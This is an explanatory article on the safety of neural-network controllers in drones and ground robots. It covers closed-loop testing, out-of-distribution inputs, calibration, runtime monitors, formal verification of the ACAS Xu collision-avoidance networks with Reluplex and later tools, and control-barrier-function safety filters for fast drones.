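# Safety of deep learning in ground and aerial robots: estimating risk, handling uncertainty and detecting abnormal behaviour

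## What a learned controller is and what can make it unsafe

A mobile robot senses its surroundings and moves through them with little or no human steering. Examples include delivery drones, driverless cars and sidewalk delivery robots. Many of these robots now depend on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training uses examples to adjust those numbers until the network's outputs are close enough to the desired ones. Training a network with many layers is called deep learning.

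Engineers don't write the rules that a trained network follows, because nobody knows how to write good rules for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian in a photograph. This leaves them without a specification to check the network against. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this first among the difficulties of using networks in safety-critical machines.

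### Where the network sits

Robot software traditionally has four parts. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) explains them using a hypothetical delivery drone. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the drone and its surroundings. Prediction estimates what other moving things will do next, planning chooses a course, and control adjusts the propellers to follow it. A single neural network can replace one or more of these parts.

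*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating the other AI teams and three human world champions. The drone uses two neural networks. The first marks the pixels of the camera image that belong to a racing gate. Conventional software combines those marks with a map of the gates and a physical model of the drone to estimate the drone's position, speed and tilt. The second, a small network with three layers of 64 neurons, turns that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second.

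*SkyDreamer* (2025), by Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues at the same laboratory, uses the same drone but removes the conventional intermediate stages. One network still reduces each image to a 64-by-64-pixel mask that marks each pixel as gate or not gate. A single larger network then takes the mask, the rotation rates, the motor speeds and a list of upcoming gates, and outputs four motor commands. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) drops the mask as well. Its network computes total thrust and three rotation rates from the current camera image, a picture of the destination and its own previous command. It receives no estimate of position, speed or tilt.

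An engineer can compare MonoRace's estimated position with the real one to see which part went wrong, but a network that maps images directly to motor commands may not contain a position estimate to check. SkyDreamer trains its network to output position and speed estimates as well, partly so that people can inspect them.

*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for Coco Robotics' sidewalk delivery robots. The network takes 16 recent camera frames, the robot's recent motion and a goal, and outputs waypoints for up to eight seconds ahead. Lower-level software turns the waypoints into wheel speeds. The network learned by imitation from about 50 hours of recordings of people driving the robots remotely. The two Delft controllers learned by reinforcement, through trial and error in a simulator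 with a numerical reward for progress through the gates.

A learned controller is control software in which a trained neural network chooses, or directly shapes, the robot's movements. A drone that uses a network only to detect obstacles and plans its path with hand-written rules does not have a learned controller. It still shares many of the same safety problems, because its planner acts on the detector's output even when it is wrong.

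### Hazard, risk and the closed loop

Safety engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a drone flying above a crowd with a nearly empty battery. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so a courier robot that often brushes against hedges may pose less risk than one that very rarely rolls into traffic.

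A safety property is a precise statement of what the robot must never do. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. A computer cannot check that statement directly, so engineers convert it into a rule about measurable quantities. The laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle must exceed the robot's stopping distance. The stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a), where v is the robot's speed, t is its reaction time and a is its braking deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 1.5 metres.

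The conversion works because the rule treats every obstacle alike. A car needs to respond differently to different obstacles. It should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow down for another vehicle, and the laser does not distinguish between them. A camera might, but only through a network that recognises people, and then the safety rule depends on the component whose mistakes it was meant to contain.

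The other basic idea is the closed loop, the cycle in which the robot senses, acts, changes its situation and senses again. Developers mostly test networks outside this loop, on recorded images or journeys, where the network's output does not affect the next image. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but they may not predict how the robot will behave in motion.

Evidence from drones suggests that a network's error on recorded flights is a poor guide to how well it flies by itself. *AirPlayground* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trained seven navigation networks on the same simulated flights through digital copies of real places. On recorded flights in familiar scenes, the network with the smallest error predicted a path for the next fifth of a second that was on average 0.54 centimetres from the expert's. When it flew by itself, it reached the goal in 21% of flights and collided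 in 49%. The network with the largest error, 8.7 centimetres, reached the goal in 50% and collided in 27.5%.

Seven networks make a small sample, and some of the gap comes from how the software uses the predictions. One network's success rate rose from 0 to 45% when the software carried out more of each predicted sequence before computing a new one, with nothing else changed. There are also two other clear causes. The first is that errors compound. A robot that drifts slightly left gets a picture from a spot where no demonstrator ever drove, so its next error is a little larger. The second is that the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Zhang and colleagues looked at 180 passes around obstacles in which the average prediction errors were about the same. When the predicted path ran closer to the obstacle than the expert had flown, 37% of passes ended in a collision with it,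 compared with 13% when the path ran wider.

The sidewalk robot gives a similar result on real pavement. He et al. compared their network with an older one that they had retrained on the same data. For each network's preferred path, the errors one second ahead were nearly equal, 0.342 against 0.353. In the street, the new network avoided a pedestrian crossing its path 76% of the time and the older one 29%. The networks differed more offline than those errors suggest, because the new network proposes several paths and the best of them was much closer to the human's. But it had also trained on artificial drifts off course paired with corrective manoeuvres, which ordinary recordings almost never contain.

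The same problem occurs in autonomous driving. In simulations described in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human driver's path (median distance 1.2 metres) than plans from completed drives (2.0 metres). *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests in which two well-known driving networks, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 89% and 93% of staged encounters with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

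Better offline scores may close part of the gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant link between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving score. A newer score, which checks a planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, ranked eight systems in almost the same order as the closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging but limited evidence about safety, because the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, and progress predicted it much better than the collision component did (0.83 against 0.45). The system with the best collision score came only fifth in the closed-loop test, apparently because it drove too cautiously.

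A closed-loop test in a simulator also does not establish whether a controller is safe. In MonoRace, simulated lap times closely matched real ones but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator left out the errors in vision-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

### Unfamiliar situations

Some uncertainty comes from chance, such as rain on a lens or noise in a sensor, which makes a reading ambiguous however much training data the model has. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which a measure of epistemic uncertainty gave promising warning of coming crashes.

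Epistemic uncertainty tends to be high when an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the network's training data. Such inputs result from a distribution shift, which can take several forms. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a network trained on daytime pictures has to work at night. In a label shift, the correct answers change in frequency, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more people on foot. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. For example, as a drone's motors wear out, the same command yields less thrust, so a network that learned the old relation is now wrong.

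The robot's own behaviour can also cause a shift. Sinha and colleagues imagine engineers who collect data with a slow, cautious drone and then use the resulting model to fly fast among other aircraft. Those aircraft react to a fast drone in ways that are not in the data.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, and it is easily confused with the conditions covered by the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that hardly appears in the training images is inside the ODD but outside what the network has learned. The second case is more awkward because the maker has promised that the car can handle such a sign.

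### Confidence, and being confidently wrong

If a network reported how sure it was, a robot could slow down or call for help in time. Most classification networks output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, but it can be treated as one only if the network is calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) defines calibration for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A calibrated robot satisfies P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c, where C is the reported confidence and Y = 1 means success. For example, it should succeed in 80% of the attempts on which it reports 80% confidence.

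Expected calibration error measures how far a robot's reported confidence is from its actual success rate. Testers group attempts by reported confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence on 100 attempts and succeeds in 70, then reports 60% on another 100 and succeeds in 50. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the expected calibration error is 0.15.

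A signal can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. A robot that succeeds in 70% of its attempts and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which attempts are likely to fail. Calibration results also apply only to the conditions in which they were measured.

A classifier can be confidently wrong because of how it usually computes its confidence. The network computes a raw score for each category it knows, and a formula called softmax raises the number e to each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. If the scores for "road", "building" and "car" are 6, 1 and 0, "road" gets 99%. The 99% means only that "road" far outscored the other two, because the formula has no option for "none of these". Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog crossing the street in front of a network whose categories do not include dogs.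 The network must assign every pixel of the dog to some other category, and it can do so with a high percentage.

*CalVLA* (2026) points out that training a controller to copy demonstrated actions does not explicitly teach it whether its behaviour will succeed. The controller's probabilities describe how well an action fits the demonstrations, not whether the robot is about to hit something.

### An unusual input is not yet a failing robot

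Sinha and colleagues argue for judging out-of-distribution inputs by their effect on the whole system, rather than treating them all as dangerous. In their example, a delivery drone may fail to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, or a tree close by. The detector makes the same kind of mistake in both cases, but only the tree is likely to cause a collision. The danger depends on how the error affects planning and control at the drone's speed and distance from the object. Networks also make mistakes on ordinary images, so familiar inputs aren't necessarily safe.

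Verraest and colleagues recorded both a crash and a successful flight outside the training conditions when testing SkyDreamer. On a large track, the drone completed five of six flights. In the crash, the drone's camera sat at an angle outside the range used in training, which the team considers the likely cause. On a smaller track, a draining battery cut the maximum motor speed from 3,200 to 2,200 radians per second, below the training minimum of 2,480. The network adjusted the flight path and the drone finished its laps.

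Risk also depends on how errors are spread over time. If a detector missed one frame in ten independently at random, the probability of ten misses in a row would be one in ten billion. At night the misses share a cause, so long runs are more likely. Sinha and colleagues therefore ask how many consecutive misses a given drone can survive, and how its software could detect a run before it grows too long.

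A runtime monitor watches the robot while it operates and raises an alarm or rejects an output when it detects a problem. It may examine the incoming images, the network's confidence or the robot's motion. Abnormal behaviour means actions or motion that depart from the robot's normal pattern, whatever the cause. A gust, a cracked propeller and a misread image can all produce the same wobble. A fallback is the action the robot takes after an alarm, when normal control is no longer trusted, such as hovering, stopping or landing. A safety filter is a milder intervention that changes the controller's command only as much as needed to maintain a safety property.

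A fallback has its own hazards. A drone in the air cannot simply do nothing, and one that lands at the first alarm may come down on a busy road.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Dangerous moments are rare, which makes both accuracy and alarms easy to misjudge. Recordings of real driving are almost entirely uneventful, according to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025). If 100 of 100,000 camera frames are dangerous, a detector that labels every frame safe is right 99.9% of the time while missing all 100 dangerous ones.

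If 100 of 100,000 frames are dangerous, a monitor that catches 95% of the dangerous frames and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 95 real alarms and 4,995 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in fifty is real, and the rest occur when the system would have acted correctly. At 30 frames a second, 100,000 frames last about 56 minutes, so the monitor would raise about three alarms every two seconds. A delivery drone that landed at each alarm could not complete its deliveries. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless frame in a thousand.

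Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers state a monitor's target as a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, instead of asking for a "robust" monitor. This is sound, but the two rates need to be read alongside how often danger occurs. Waiting for several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays the warning, and it helps less when neighbouring frames cause errors for the same reason.

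Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n.

SkyDreamer flew 15 flights on its small tracks without a crash, which puts the upper limit on its crash rate at about 20% per flight. Counting its 75 laps instead would give 4% per lap, but the five laps in each flight share a battery and a camera mounting, so they are hardly independent. The 15 flights also exclude one that the team aborted when the software failed to register a passed gate. Counting that flight as a failure raises the upper limit for failures of any kind to about 26% per flight. To show that a drone crashes less than once in 10,000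 flights, an operator would need about 30,000 flights without a crash, all with the same software and in conditions like those of later use.

Testing alone cannot show that a robot is safe, so its protection depends on what its designers mean by safe, what signals danger and what the robot does in response. The definition of safe must be precise enough for a test to show that the robot fails to meet it. In the sidewalk trials, safe meant getting past a pedestrian who walked across the robot's path. On the longest route, 400 metres, a human operator followed the robot and took control when it left its course or hit something. Without an operator, software has to detect danger and respond to it.

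## Networks that keep unmanned aircraft apart: proving properties of ACAS Xu

Formal verification is an alternative to testing. A program searches for an input that makes a network break a stated property, and either finds one or proves that none exists in the range it searched. Researchers developed much of this field using one example, a set of small networks that compute which way an unmanned aircraft should turn when another aircraft comes near.

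### A two-gigabyte table squeezed into three megabytes

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories to the aircraft that carries it, called the ownship, to help it avoid colliding with another aircraft, called the intruder. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four advisories call for a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second), to the left or right.

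*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the advice originally came from a table. The designers modelled an encounter as a chain of decisions with uncertain results, then used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score every advisory in 120 million situations. Seven variables define a situation: the five below, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

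| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π |
| ψ | the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers had thinned out the table by a factor of 180. Certifying new computers for aircraft is slow and expensive, and the older ones would need the scores to fit in less than about 120 megabytes.

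Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. A single network took up 2.4 megabytes but needed 50 times as long as the table to give an answer. So they trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each takes the five remaining numbers as input and outputs five scores, one per advisory. In the version that most researchers study, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen, and each network has 300 hidden units in six layers, with about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Together the 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

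In ten million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was nearly the same with the table (1.47 per 10,000 encounters) and with the networks (1.45). It was 1.85 with an earlier batch of 45 networks, before the team changed its training method.

The networks were a prototype. Official development still centred on the table in 2017, when Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*. Their method could check networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. A year later, Julian and colleagues wrote that using neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics was unprecedented. The 2020 industry standard for ACAS Xu, RTCA's DO-386, also specifies tables.

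### Writing the expectations as formulas

Katz and colleagues turned ten expectations about the advice into formulas. Each formula gives a range for every input and a condition on the scores. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the ownship:

If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

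In other words, the network must order some turn. Property 5 concerns a slow intruder that is very near and approaching from the left, and it names the turn:

One property of ACAS Xu requires the network to give "strong right" the lowest score, which makes it the advised turn, when an intruder is close and approaching nearly head-on from the left. The property covers intruders at a distance ρ of 250 to 400 feet and an angle θ of 0.2 to 0.4 radians from the ownship's heading. The intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, ψ, must be between −π and −π + 0.005 radians. The ownship's speed v_own ranges from 100 to 400 feet per second, and the intruder's speed v_int from 0 to 400 feet per second.

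Property 8 applies to the one network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds of vertical separation. With so much time left, the network should either continue the weak left turn or end it:

One property to check for ACAS Xu is that "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score whenever the intruder is 0 to 60,760 feet away (ρ), its direction relative to the aircraft's heading (θ) is between −π and −0.75π radians, its heading relative to the aircraft's (ψ) is between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, and both aircraft are flying at 600 to 1,200 feet per second (v_own and v_int).

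To check a formula, the solver searches the ranges for an input whose scores violate the condition. If it finds one, the property is false. If it proves that none exists, the property is true for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

### How Reluplex searches

The networks' hidden units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum, b, of the previous layer's outputs, then outputs b if it is positive and 0 if it isn't, so ReLU(b) = max(0, b). A unit is active when b is positive and inactive otherwise. If we knew the state of every unit, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities that the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, could solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

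Reluplex (the name joins ReLU and simplex) delays deciding whether each unit is active or inactive. It treats the sum entering a unit, b, and the number leaving it, f, as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU rule f = max(0, b), and it repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive, only after it has repaired the same unit five times.

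A toy network with two ReLUs illustrates both the repairs and the splitting. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. The first unit receives b₁ = x, the second receives b₂ = −x, and the output is y = f₁ + f₂.

Suppose someone expects y to stay below 0.5. Reluplex looks for a counterexample with y ≥ 0.5, starting with every variable at 0.

1. y is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5. Because y = f₁ + f₂, it also raises f₁ to 0.5.
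2. Now b₁ = 0 and f₁ = 0.5, which a ReLU does not allow. The solver raises b₁ to 0.5.
3. Because b₁ = x, the input x becomes 0.5, and b₂ becomes −0.5.
4. The second unit has f₂ = 0, which is correct for a negative sum. Everything now fits, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample, and the solver never had to split.

Now suppose y is expected to stay below 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the ranges alone allow y to reach 2. The solver can try f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5, but f₁ = 1 requires x = 1, which forces f₂ to 0. Correcting one unit's value keeps making the other's wrong, so after a few rounds the solver splits on the first unit.

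If the first unit is active, x is at least 0 and f₁ = x. Then b₂ = −x cannot be positive, so f₂ = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0 and f₁ = 0. Then f₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Since y stays below 1.5 in both cases, the property is proved. Two units have four combinations of states, but the solver needed only two cases because the first unit's state determined the second's.

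The same thing happened on a larger scale with the ACAS Xu networks. After splitting on about a tenth of the units, Reluplex could often determine the state of all the others from the narrowed ranges. This is not guaranteed, though. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

| Property | Networks checked | Outcome | Hours on decided cases |
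|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: some turn | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
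| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | refuted | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of 171 cases, refuted it in 36 and left five undecided. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. They may well be right, but they revised the expectation after seeing the result. The remaining refutation, of property 8, revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table it was supposed to copy, as simulations had already suggested, and the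 team planned to retrain it.

### Faster tools, and how far to trust them

Verification tools now compete every year. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and the 2026 ranking lists thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The ACAS Xu set in this competition has 186 questions, including properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Three tools answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Their answers covered property 7 and the four cases of property 1 that Reluplex had failed to solve.

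The leading tools mostly compute a guaranteed range for every unit in the network, layer by layer, and check whether even the worst possible output satisfies the property. If it might not, they split the problem and compute the ranges again for each part, running thousands of these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. Many of the ACAS Xu questions are now easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes ranges without splitting the problem, settled half of them.

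The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions on the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Network size and question difficulty still matter, though. The winner decided 38 of 60 questions about image classifiers, a set chosen to include many that are hard to verify.

Solvers round numbers in their arithmetic, so their proofs can be wrong. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error at regular intervals and rebuilt its equations when the error passed one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer. The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, whereas the aircraft's computer rounds.

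Rounding also made it harder to judge the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside the stated ranges, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the inputs had to satisfy the ranges exactly. The organisers still allowed output errors of up to 0.0001, but counterexamples that relied on this allowance could not overturn another tool's proof.

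Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample on the main track. The winner did so once, Vibecheck never, and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. These counts probably miss some errors. If a tool wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers usually cannot detect the error, except on a few sets built with known answers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

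### From one advisory to a whole flight

Even a flawless proof of property 3 establishes very little about collisions, because the turn that the network is certain to order comes too late. Two aircraft flying at each other at 980 and 960 feet per second cover the last 1,800 feet in less than a second. If they are at the same height, a strong turn started at 1,800 feet moves the ownship about a dozen feet sideways before the two are within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

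Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead analysed the closed loop, in which the networks issue a new advisory every second and the aircraft responds. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact compliance with each advisory, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system.

They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks received them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on them instead of reasoning about ReLUs. Then they divided the collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards. For each group, their program computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeated this second by second.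 If no states remained, no flight could end in a collision in that group. If the program reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete flight from a normal start to a collision.

It found a collision within about a minute. The collision also happened when Bak and Tran replayed the flight with the original networks and no rounding.

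In the most worrying case, a fast intruder comes up from behind a slow ownship that is already moving out of its path. The system first reports no conflict. Then, with the intruder still more than 54,000 feet away, it orders a right turn and keeps the ownship turning right for 54 seconds, back into the intruder's path, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart. Given the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list, the two aircraft would have passed more than 4,200 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight.

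Another collision probably results from how the input encodes direction. When the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, the angle θ jumps from −π to π, although the intruder's actual direction has barely changed. At that moment the advice switches from weak left to strong right, and a few seconds later the aircraft collide. In a third case the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

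Random simulation rarely finds collisions. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 in 1.5 million random encounters at equal height, and 0.07 when the aircraft started at different heights. In 150 million random encounters at equal height, no ownship that collided was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

These results don't measure the collision risk in real traffic, because the search looks for any possible collision, however unlikely. Julian and colleagues instead estimated how often collisions occur in a realistic mix of encounters. Both results can be true, since a system can reduce collisions overall and still cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. Bak and Tran did not run their search on the original table, so it is unclear which faults came from the compression and which the networks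 copied from the table.

The same method can produce proofs under narrower conditions. With the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that no collision can occur. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, so the system on an aircraft would have to round its inputs too. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft that approach head-on at more than 2,000 feet per second can enter and leave the 500-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran describe how to extend the analysis to continuous time, but they did not do it.

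Proofs about the whole control loop remain a smaller field. Four tools entered a separate yearly competition for neural networks inside control loops in 2026. Some researchers instead combine the loop into a single network that ordinary tools can check. The cersyve questions in the main competition join a controller, a model of the machine's motion and a learned safety certificate, a function that marks a set of states as safe (a relative of the control barrier functions in the next case). The tool must prove that the marked states obey the safety rule and that the machine never leaves that set. Three tools answered all 12 questions, but the machines had at most six state variables, and any such proof depends on the accuracy of the motion model.

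### Why camera images are harder

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are five numbers with a physical meaning. An engineer can write "an intruder straight ahead" as a range of angles, but no similar formula defines "a pedestrian ahead" in a camera image.

One way around this is to start from a particular image and prove that small changes to it do not alter the network's answer. MetaRoom, a set of verification problems from indoor robotics, applies this to camera movements. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, and a real robot's camera moves further than that between two frames.

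The other way is to put an image-generating network in front of the network under test. In one competition set, the generator receives the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws what a car's camera would show. The network under test then estimates the distance from that picture. Together the two networks have only five inputs, which makes it easy to write the property that the estimated distance must be close to the true one. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12. Another set does the same for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. These proofs cover only pictures the generator can draw, so they do not apply in fog if it never draws fog.

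## A drone flying fast among obstacles: a safety filter on a learned controller

Proofs like those for ACAS Xu are largely infeasible for a drone that steers by camera, but engineers can instead check each of its network's commands before the drone carries it out. A safety filter does so using a rule about distance and speed, and replaces any command that breaks the rule with the closest one that satisfies it.

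Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, fitted such a filter to a four-rotor drone. They write that it moves the network's commands onto a "provably safe set". With the filter, the simulated drone completed all 400 test runs at 5 metres per second, but fewer than half at 9. The proof is sound, but its conditions often don't hold for a fast drone among obstacles.

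### How the network learned to fly

The network receives a depth image of 100 by 60 pixels, whose pixels record distance instead of colour. It also receives the drone's velocity and tilt, its previous command, its altitude and the goal's position. It outputs a total thrust and three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) a hundred times a second, and a conventional flight controller adjusts the motors to match.

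Training used reinforcement learning in a simulator, with 1,000 drones flying at once through 16 scenes of trees and cylinders. Five of the reward's seven parts gave points for reaching the goal or penalised collisions, jerky commands, and straying from the permitted speeds or heights. The other two relied on a complete map of the scene, which is available in training but not in flight.

The navigation reward increases with progress along the shortest route around the obstacles, computed in advance with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method. A reward for straight-line progress tends to lead drones into U-shaped dead ends. The safety reward penalises approaching an obstacle too fast for the remaining distance. Let b be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin, and ḃ its rate of change. The penalty starts when ḃ + γb drops below zero, where γ is a positive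 constant. A drone 2 metres outside the margin may therefore approach twice as fast as one 1 metre outside it. Doubling the margin instead gave a lower success rate in a test at 5 metres per second (87% against 92.5%), because a wide fixed margin closes off narrow gaps.

A penalty only discourages collisions, and the trained network still makes mistakes. The filter applies a related rule to every command in flight.

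### From a safe distance to a limit on acceleration

The rule comes from control barrier functions, which Ames and Xu (2016) developed with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the general theory. An engineer chooses a function B of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero on the boundary and negative when the robot is unsafe. The states where B is zero or more form the safe set. This set is forward invariant if a robot that starts in it never leaves it.

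In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a set is forward invariant exactly when B never decreases on the boundary. A control barrier function extends this condition to the inside of the set. B may decrease there, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

Ḃ ≥ −pB, where p is a positive constant.

If p is 4, B may fall by at most 32 units per second when B is 8, and by at most 4 when B is 1. B can approach zero but cannot cross it.

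For the drone, let r be the vector from the nearest obstacle point to the drone, and r_safe the distance it must keep. Then B = |r|² − r_safe². If the obstacle stands still, r changes at the drone's velocity v, so

Ḃ = 2r·v.

The product r·v is negative when the drone is approaching. (Zhang and colleagues describe r as running from the drone to the obstacle, but their derivatives are right only for the opposite direction.)

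There is an obstacle to using the rule directly. Thrust and tilt determine the drone's acceleration a, and a does not appear in Ḃ. It appears only after differentiating again:

B̈ = 2|v|² + 2r·a.

The solution is to apply the slow-decrease rule twice, which makes this a high-order control barrier function:

1. Define ψ = Ḃ + pB. As long as ψ is zero or more, B cannot become negative.
2. Keep ψ at zero or more in the same way, by requiring ψ̇ + qψ ≥ 0 for a second positive constant q.
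3. Write this out in terms of B. It becomes B̈ + α₁Ḃ + α₀B ≥ 0, where α₁ = p + q and α₀ = pq.

Inserting the derivatives gives the limit that the filter enforces:

2r·a ≥ −2|v|² − α₁Ḃ − α₀B.

At any instant the right-hand side is just a number, so this is one linear limit on the acceleration.

If the limit holds at all times, then ψ(t) ≥ ψ(0)e^(−qt), so ψ stays at zero or more if it starts there. It follows that B(t) ≥ B(0)e^(−pt), so B also stays at zero or more if it starts there. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) gives this proof and its conditions. The drone must start outside the protected distance, it must not start with too much speed towards the obstacle (ψ(0) ≥ 0), and at every moment there must be an allowed command that it can carry out.

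The coefficients must also satisfy α₁² ≥ 4α₀ for p and q to be positive real numbers. With α₁ = 2 and α₀ = 16, for example, B could oscillate through zero. Zhang and colleagues state only that both coefficients must be positive, and tuned them by trial.

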